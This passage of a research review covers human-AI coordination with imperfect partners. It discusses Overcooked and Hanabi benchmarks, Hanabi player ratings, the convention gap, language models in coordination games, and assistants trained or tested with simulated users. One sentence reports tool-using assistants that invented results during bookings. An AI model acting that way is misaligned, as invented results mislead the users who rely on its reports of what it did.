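They suspect that the game moved too fast for people to react. That is plausible, because a three-minute game has roughly 1,200 steps, or about 0.15 seconds per step. Many of the recorded pauses may reflect the game's speed more than the players' strategy. But the agent still has to work with players who react slowly, and the data can't show whether a particular pause was due to slowness, confusion or sensible waiting.

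Researchers have handled stuck human proxies in different ways. Carroll and colleagues made a cook take a random action if it was stuck in one place for more than three steps. The developers of PECAN, a method that sorts its partners by skill, kept this rule and also removed "do nothing" from the proxy's choices. Mahlau and colleagues did the same when they tested their own agent, Albatross, which scored 37.6% more than PECAN on average. A human proxy may therefore stand still most of the time in one study and never choose to wait in another. Removing the pauses makes the proxy more active, but also removes one way in which people are imperfect partners.

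Benchmark scores are also harder to interpret because studies use different versions of the game. In one version, a cook can start cooking before all the ingredients are in the pot, which produces a worthless soup. Earlier versions did not allow this, so the same careless action could ruin a soup in one study and have no effect in another. Mahlau and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell which version a study used.

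### Two populations of Hanabi players

In Hanabi, the choice of players matters even more. The two-player human games released for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, whose players follow the H-Group conventions, average 23.37 points, while the human games from Board Game Arena used for piKL3 average 15.88. A proxy built from the Board Game Arena games represents a much wider range of ability than one built from the challenge's games, which come from a skilled community.

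Play in the full collection behind the challenge's proxies is almost as strong as in the released part. Its two-player games average 23.09 points, with a standard deviation of 2.16. Dizdarević and colleagues report a lowest score of 1 for two players and 2 for three, so no game scored zero. Either these players never lost all three lives or the collection leaves out the games in which they did. Either way, the proxies had no examples of human play that led to such a loss.

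The proxies still make mistakes. In the game the researchers reviewed move by move, for example, a player misread which card a hint pointed to and played the wrong one. But two copies of a two-player proxy almost never lose all their lives, so few of their mistakes are disastrous with a partner that plays the same way.

Skilled partners can also repair misunderstandings. H-Group players use "fix clues", extra hints that correct a false impression before it causes a mistake, and the proxy gave three in the reviewed game. A beginner may not notice that the agent is about to play the wrong card. The challenge could therefore make an agent look more robust than it would be with weaker players.

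The challenge mostly tests how well an agent fits in with skilled players who use conventions, and only incidentally how well it tolerates error. An agent can do well without knowing the H-Group system. Off-belief learning used no human data and had the best two-player score among the entries, so sensible play that others can interpret helps a lot with strong partners.

The same agent scored lower with the Board Game Arena clone, which plays worse and follows different conventions. Researchers could separate the two effects by changing the clone's error rate while keeping its conventions fixed. A simple way to do this is to test agents with the clone both when it samples its actions and when it always takes the most probable one, since it makes many more errors when sampling. An agent's relative drop in score between these two versions would be better evidence of error tolerance than either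 score alone.

Neither version would be inconsistent in all the ways a human partner can be. The challenge's proxies retain information about the current game and can react when the agent does something unexpected, but their weights are fixed and they carry nothing over to the next game. They therefore don't reproduce how a person learns an agent's habits over several games, gets tired or decides to try a new convention.

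### What a test of inconsistency would need

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) argues that a test of partner modelling needs what it calls collaborative pressure, meaning that the agent's best policy depends on its partner's hidden characteristics. If the same routine works with every partner, an agent can score well without distinguishing between them.

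Next, the researcher has to control how often the partner errs. Albatross comes close to this. Its developers trained a model that can play at any level of rationality, using a setting that works like $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. At 0 the model moves at random, and at 10 it plays almost as well as it can. They tested Albatross with partners across this range, both when it had to estimate the setting and when it was given the true value. The difference between the two scores measures how much misjudging a partner's skill hurts performance. The estimate usually settled within 20 to 30 steps, but greatly overestimating the partner's rationality reduced the score sharply.

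These partners still make independent errors at a fixed rate, and Albatross had trained with the same partner model. Scripted partners were less like the ones it trained with. In Coordination Ring, with a partner that left onions everywhere, Albatross scored 143.9 and hidden-utility self-play scored 121.2. In Asymmetric Advantages, with a partner that only put onions in pots, hidden-utility self-play scored 376.8 and Albatross scored 342.5. The method that handles one flaw best may not be the best for another, so a benchmark should report scores for each flaw separately.

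Some partners lack an ability altogether. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests this case in a version of Overcooked where one partner can't handle vegetables, another can't cut or deliver, and a third can't handle plates or deliver. Each deficit is clearly defined, but a planner controls all three partners, so they use their remaining abilities well.

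A test of inconsistency also needs partners who change during a game. Let $J(A)$ be the team's score when the partner plays in style $A$ throughout, and let $J(A\to B)$ be the score when it switches to style $B$ halfway. The average cost of a switch is then

$$C=\frac{J(A)+J(B)-J(A\to B)-J(B\to A)}{2}.$$

The steady partners and the switching partners both play each style for one first half and one second half, so $C$ should be near zero if the agent adjusts at once and the first half leaves the kitchen in a similar state either way. Suppose the steady partners earn 100 and 80 points and the switching partners earn 70 and 60. The averages are 90 and 65, so $C$ is 25 points per game. Without the steady partners for comparison, a low score with a switching partner might only mean that style $B$ is harder to work with.

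In repeated games, the partner learns from one game to the next. To tell whether the agent or the partner had adapted, researchers would need to compare this partner with one that never learns.

Finally, a benchmark should report bad games as well as the mean, for instance by giving the average of the worst tenth. A team that often succeeds but sometimes collapses needs a different remedy from one that always plays moderately well. The Hanabi challenge publishes medians alongside means, which gives some idea of the spread. Other-play averaged 13.91 points with the two-player proxies, but its median was 19. At least half its games therefore scored 19 or more, so the worse half averaged at most about 8.8.

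The worst case should cover only partners who are trying to do the task, since a saboteur can bring any agent's score to zero.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published benchmark that combines all these conditions. Existing tests cover parts of them.

| Condition | Closest test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled error rate | Albatross's partners of varying rationality | Errors are independent of one another |
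| Controlled lack of ability | Overcooked partners with missing skills | Partners otherwise plan well |
| Change during a game | TALENTS's partner switch | Both partners are simulated |
| Repeated games | CooT's 50-game series | Partners do not learn |
| Rare or severe failures | Knott and colleagues' unit tests | Each covers one brief situation |

Recorded games could supply realistic error rates for such a benchmark. A Hanabi benchmark could start with a partner that misplays about 5% of its cards, as people did in Fukushima and colleagues' public games. It could then raise the error rate step by step, keeping the partner's conventions the same, to find the rate at which each agent stops being useful.

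## Does a higher score make an agent a better partner?

Even a benchmark with realistically flawed partners would measure only the points a team earns. A person may also care whether the agent's moves make sense and whether it acts on what they tell it. Two studies of Hanabi players found that players' judgements of these qualities can differ sharply from the team's score.

### Similar scores, different opinions

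Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, expected people to score higher with a learned agent and to prefer it. They compared a learned agent, trained with other-play, to SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. After every game, the participants rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, such as whether they understood the agent's intentions. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

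Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparisons, including trust, reliability and overall preference. Opinion was split on the eighth, mental workload. Comments suggested that some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

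Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, but all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 more experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner they can't predict.

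With only 29 people and no control over the cards dealt, the study could have missed a real difference in score. It also tested only one learned agent, so people may have disliked that agent's habits rather than learned agents in general.

### Which measures predicted people's ratings

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), helps to settle that question. It recruited 241 people, who each played with two of eight agents. The agents included SmartBot, other-play, three levels of off-belief learning and one that moved at random. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to value points. A teamwork rating from 0 to 35 combined six of each person's answers, on topics such as trust, predictability and mutual understanding.

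The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people do not dislike learned agents in general. Participants again rated the other-play agent poorly, but this time they rated SmartBot similarly. This may be because most of the new participants came from a general subject pool, and novices in the first study had rated the two agents about equally.

The researchers then checked which measures of an agent's play predicted its teamwork rating. All the measures except the score with people came from games between agents. A measure with a correlation near 0 is a poor predictor of the rating.

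| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Dependence of one player's action on the last | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

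The random agent plays so badly that it inflates several of these correlations. Without it, the score with people accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Variety of actions accounts for about 9%. This is the entropy of the agent's choices,

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of moves on which the agent takes action $x$. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, and highest for one that uses every action equally often.

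The measure of how much one player's action depends on the previous one has the highest correlation in both columns, but the researchers fitted a curve to it and straight lines to the other measures. A curve can follow the data more closely, so the comparison is not quite fair.

None of these measures strongly predicts the ratings, and leaving out the random agent leaves only seven agents to compare. Of those seven, the three off-belief agents had the most varied actions and were among the best liked, but any other trait that sets them apart would also correlate with the ratings. A designer who rewarded variety in training could therefore be rewarding the wrong trait. The random agent had the most varied actions of all, and people rated it lowest.

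More direct evidence about obvious blunders comes from a button that participants could press whenever their partner's last move looked questionable. The card was already known to be unplayable in 43% of the presses that followed a play by the agent, and known to be playable in 13% of those that followed a discard. Such moves are rare, so people evidently notice them. But most presses followed moves that were not provably bad, so a filter that blocked only provable blunders would still allow many of the moves that people question.

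Siu and colleagues also estimate that the teamwork rating falls by 9 points for each percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable. None of the seven non-random agents did this on more than about 0.5% of turns, so that estimate goes beyond the data.

A good move can also look like a blunder. Siu and colleagues recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo that observers first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. The misunderstanding did not hurt AlphaGo, but a Hanabi partner who takes a clever hint for a mistake may respond wrongly, and the team then loses the benefit of the hint.

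### The convention gap

Ratings can show that a person feels misunderstood, but not how much the two players actually read into each other's moves. Fukushima and colleagues estimate this from recorded Hanabi games with a measure they call the convention gap. If $\hat p_i$ is a played card's literal chance of failing, given only the visible cards and the content of the hints, the gap over $N$ plays is

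$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it did not. A positive gap means that cards failed less often than the literal information predicted.

In the paper's example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The player then counts the unseen copies, leaving out those on the stacks.

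| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable now |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 such plays and 20 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 20 = 42.5 percentage points.

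Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only information revealed in the game. In a simulation that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

They then measured the gap in games between people, games between people and AI partners, and simulated games between rule-based agents. They also tested five levels of off-belief learning in self-play.

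| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
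| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level off-belief agents played cards that looked riskier on the literal evidence, yet they failed less often than level 1 agents. These results fit the way the agents train.

Much of the near-zero result for rule-based agents comes from caution. On 82% of their plays, the card was certain to succeed, so the play added nothing to the gap whatever the partner meant. On the remaining plays, the gap was −3.5 points for these agents and +45.2 for pairs of people.

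### Why a larger gap is not always better

A player can have a large gap because they take risks a more careful player would avoid. Full, one of the AI partners in the human games, interprets the hints it receives as instructions. Its own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15.4% of the time. Intentional and Outer, two agents that are more cautious than Full, had gaps of zero and almost never misplayed a card.

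A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention. If one player tends to hint at playable cards and the other plays whatever the hint points to, the played cards will succeed more often than the literal odds, even without any agreement. In one simulation, a simple pair of this kind reached a gap of +15.5 points.

An average can also hide a problem when positive and negative gaps cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was about zero, but the gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to and slightly positive on the rest.

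The human figures depend on who was playing. The pairs of people came from the hanab.live community, which emphasizes conventions, so +26.2 is probably near the high end for human players. In the games with AI partners, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. Weighting participants equally lowers the gap from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

### Preventing a partner's mistakes

The most useful results for an agent with an error-prone partner are the mistakes people made with different agents. Outer gives hints only to add information, while Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action. When a person played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional.

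Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but only 43.5% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57% to 59% for the other two agents. So people who took a hint to mean "play this" were wrong more often with Outer. Teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional under the published scoring rule, so choosing hints that people could act on probably also helped the score.

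People may also read meaning into an agent's moves that is not there. When pairs of people played cards that no hint had pointed to, 22.3% of those plays failed, compared with a predicted 68.5%. With AI partners, 84.3% failed, compared with a predicted 72.2%. Mistaken inferences from the agent's other moves could explain the higher failure rate with AI partners, but the gap alone cannot confirm this, and these cards made up only about 5% of plays in each group.

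Siu and colleagues distinguish between legibility, where an agent's actions reveal its intentions, and predictability, where they match what the partner expects. A cook who always fills the top pot is predictable. One who chooses a different pot each time can still be legible by setting off early enough for the partner to see which pot it is heading for.

Both qualities should help a person recover from mistakes. A Hanabi player who has given a misleading hint can correct it only if they can guess how the agent will interpret it. A cook who has dropped an onion in the wrong place can leave it there if they can see the agent coming to collect it. An agent that people can't understand may also make them less reliable. The participants who gave up on the other-play agent became worse partners. Agents trained on games between people would rarely encounter partners who have given up in this way.

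Some evidence suggests that people value these qualities, but it doesn't separate them from skill. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students rated three Hanabi partners for cooperativeness on a six-point scale. Human partners averaged 4.1, a rule-based agent 3.7 and a learned agent 2.4. People gave higher ratings to agents they found transparent and predictable (correlations of 0.76 for the rule-based agent and 0.62 for the learned one), but the correlations with perceived competence were just as high, at 0.76 and 0.67. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, so its low rating may simply reflect poor play with people.

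Outside Hanabi, people have often preferred the agents that score higher. In an Overcooked trial with 59 people, *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) found that the agent that outscored ordinary self-play was also the one people preferred, in all but one kitchen. In a trial with 20 people, *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) found that people preferred the agent that scored highest on four of five layouts. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports that its agent scored higher without being rated substantially worse.

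Some of that agreement may arise because a good result improves people's opinion of their partner. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes 21 games in which winners gave their AI teammate an average trust score of 3.36 out of 6, while those who didn't win gave 2.44.

The two sets of results can be compatible. An Overcooked agent that blocks the corridor loses the team points and annoys the person, so it does badly on both measures. The two Hanabi agents in the 2021 study scored about the same on average, so other qualities could have more influence on which one people preferred. This does not explain why the three people who scored far more with the other-play agent still rejected it.

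A predictable agent can still be a poor partner, as with a self-play cook that only ever uses one pot. Predictability can also conflict with adaptation, because an agent that changes its strategy to suit a new situation stops doing what its partner has learned to expect. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) sensibly uses separate questionnaire items for whether the agent adapted to the person and whether it acted consistently.

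## How do language models cope with imperfect partners?

Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots, learn from human-written text, including guides to cooperative games. They may therefore already know conventions that an agent trained only by playing would have to discover. Hanabi is a natural test because its players publish their conventions. Off-belief agents lack people's indirect hints, but in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, people did no better than a level-2 agent on the conventions that both used. A model that had read about indirect hints could in principle use them from its first game.

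### DeepSeek-R1 and the human proxies

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues paired the human proxies from their Hanabi challenge with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model had no special training in Hanabi. One prompt described only the current state of the game, and another also explained the H-Group conventions, which the proxies follow.

| Prompt | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
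|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game state only | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Game state and conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |

Explaining the conventions nearly doubled the two-player score, so DeepSeek-R1 had not been making full use of them unprompted. Even with the explanation, it scored less than half as much as off-belief learning. A median of zero means the team lost all its lives in at least half the games. With the longer prompt, the other games must have averaged at least 19.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore cooperate well with the proxies, but misplayed cards often reduced the score to zero.

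In three-player games, the explanation made almost no difference. Both versions scored slightly more than regularised self-play, the best of the agents trained within the challenge's data limit. But this lead is weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 plays better, because it played only 100 games in each setting, compared with 1,000 for the other agents. When many games score zero and many others 18 or more, an average over 100 games can easily be off by a point.

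As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a newer language model with these proxies.

### Hanabi among language models

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 2025-generation models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games at each team size. Models that reason before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others less than 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people.

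Teams in this study kept their points after losing all their lives, so their scores are not comparable with scores from games with the human proxies. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in this study's two-player games and 5.43 with the proxies. The scoring rule, the prompt and the partner all differed, and any of them could have contributed to the gap.

Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. A model that forgets an earlier hint is itself an imperfect partner, as a person would be. In one version, the prompt listed the cards each player could still be holding. In another, the models had to work this out from their own notes. Without the list, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower on average, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower.

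Language models may still lose less performance than game-trained agents when their partner changes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in an earlier benchmark matched or beat specially trained agents in Overcooked and performed no worse with unseen partners. Ramesh and colleagues added one Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the single-model teams' averages of 14.9 and 11.3, and their performance did not collapse as that of self-play agents commonly does. The researchers call their evidence preliminary because it covers only one pair of models.

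They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on positions from o3's games, using another language model's ratings of the possible moves as the reward. Its score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini. Its win rate also rose from 61% to 73% in a different cooperative game, in which ten players guess numbers that must add up to a hidden total. However, the ratings reflect a language model's standard of good play, and the researchers did not test the trained model with people.

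### A risky signal or a safe fallback

Hanabi requires memory, planning and conventions, so you can't tell from a low score which of them failed. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) used much smaller games. One is the cat-or-dog game, in which Alice can show Bob the pet for a safe 5 points or signal for a possible 10. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they would be tested with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score in those tests.

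Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 took the same light to mean a dog, and each model's written reasoning treated its own code as the usual one. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning had included the point that neither code was inherently better. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always chose to show the pet.

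The researchers also tested three models from 2026 at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The table gives the share of trials in which each model, playing Alice, showed Bob the pet.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

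In the remaining trials the models signalled, and none ended the game early for 1 point. More reasoning made all three more cautious, especially Claude Opus 5. It had the opposite effect on the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. Newer models are not reliably more cautious. GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 75% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

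A private code should be safest with an identical partner. GPT-5.2 showed the pet only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. But it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information even for its copy.

Some codes also depended on wording that a partner might not share. The researchers asked models to write programs that play both roles, and these programs often assigned meanings by alphabetical order. That rule fails if one model reads the instructions in English and the other reads them in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

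Language models did better when a signal had an obvious meaning. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in the other player's hand. The two cards may share a colour or shape, or the guesser may have to reason by elimination. The models matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used the same strategies, apart from occasional mistakes that people would be unlikely to make.

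In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures occurred because the players assumed different conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle", under which every hinted card will eventually be played, but the player giving the hint had not followed it. The models evidently know some human conventions, but they are poor at judging whether their partner is using them.

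### What a shared instruction changes

Hayler and colleagues tried to correct this with a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that separate developers could agree to include in their prompts. It is an instruction for the model to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well mean the opposite.

Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played the cat-or-dog game with this coordination text. Across all pairings of two different models, the published scores average 2.9 points with the ordinary prompt and 4.8 with worked examples from three other games. With the coordination text, every pairing scored 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain.

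The text makes a model behave much like a grounded agent, with the same drawback. In a ten-round version of the game, partners can establish a code as they play, while taking the safe option every time earns 50 points. When each model played with a copy of itself, adding the text lowered the average score from 95.8 to 50 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 82.7 to 50 for GPT-5.2. The text eliminated scores below 50, which had occurred in 4% of Grok's games and 16% of GPT-5.2's, but it also stopped the models from using what they could have learned about their partner.

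It can also make each player wait for the other to go first. In a game where two players must take turns crossing a fragile bridge, this raised the failure rate for pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast from 14% to 30%. The text did not improve scores in the reduced Hanabi either.

An automated search found a shorter text that worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. It tells the model to prefer actions that would be reasonable under any of several ways the partner might interpret the situation. That advice should also help with a partner who misreads signals, but the study didn't include deliberately error-prone partners or people. The study also changed only the prompts and the software around the models, so it's unknown whether training on the same principle would work better.

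### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Most people encounter language models as assistants, and a common difficulty for an assistant is a user who hasn't fully explained what they want. Standard training rewards each reply separately, which favours a complete-looking answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for the conversation it leads to:

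$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\right].$$

Here $m$ is the reply, $h$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal, and $f$ is what follows. $R^*$ combines success at the task with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. The average is estimated by having GPT-4o-mini play the user for the next few turns. This simulated user has the same role as the human clone in Overcooked.

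The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and a version that interacted with the simulated user throughout training.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
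| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported 18.5% average improvement over the prompted model is relative. The absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and maths tasks.

Training with a simulated partner also worked well with real people, at least for writing. In a study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The study did not vary how clearly people expressed themselves, so it can't show whether the assistant helped unclear users most.

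Training a model to handle unclear users can make it ask unnecessary questions when the user is clear. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study also complained that it asked for information they had already given.

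### Users who make the task harder

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested assistants that make bookings and change orders by operating a database. GPT-4.1-mini played a cooperative customer or one with a difficult habit:

- asking for services the assistant cannot provide;
- digressing, and complaining if the assistant ignores the digression;
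- getting angry about delays and failures;
- sending very short or half-finished messages.

An assistant succeeded only if the database ended up exactly as it should. The table gives success rates on travel and restaurant bookings for three of the five models tested.

| Assistant | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressions | Anger | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
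| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

Digressions reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to a cooperative customer across all five models and a second, harder benchmark, τ-bench. Even the success rate of GPT-4.1-mini, the most robust assistant, fell to 76.1% on the bookings when the customer both digressed and sent incomplete messages.

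Some assistants repeatedly looked up the same instructions or invented results. Others apologised to angry customers so often that they reached the 30-step limit. A real service might not have this limit, but its customers might not wait that long.

Training with difficult customers helped a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, handle them without reducing its success with cooperative ones. When the researchers trained it only on conversations with cooperative customers, it succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who made impossible requests. Training that included all four difficult habits raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%. The same simulator produced the training and test conversations, which probably inflated the results.

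### How simulated users differ from people

Shim and colleagues' customers are difficult, but they still give the assistant everything it needs. A program tracks which facts the customer has given, and the researchers rerun any conversation that leaves one out. Real customers may forget a detail, give the wrong date or change their minds about where they want to go. None of the four habits covers these errors, so the tests are a better measure of how assistants handle irritating users than of how they handle mistaken ones.

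Nine annotators preferred these simulated customers to a simpler simulation in about 70% of comparisons. No real customers attempted the tasks, so the result only compares two simulations. An assistant that practises with a language model may also adapt to that model's particular behaviour, just as a Hanabi agent can learn to exploit a model trained to imitate human players.

These results carry over only partly to games with a shared reward. The user and the assistant want roughly the same outcome, but only the assistant operates the database, and either can clear up a misunderstanding by asking, whereas a Hanabi player can't ask what a hint meant. τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a closer match because the user can also act on the shared system. The assistant may therefore have to guide the user through steps it cannot carry out itself. This user is simulated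 too, and the assistant's score doesn't measure how often the simulated user makes the mistakes a real person would make.
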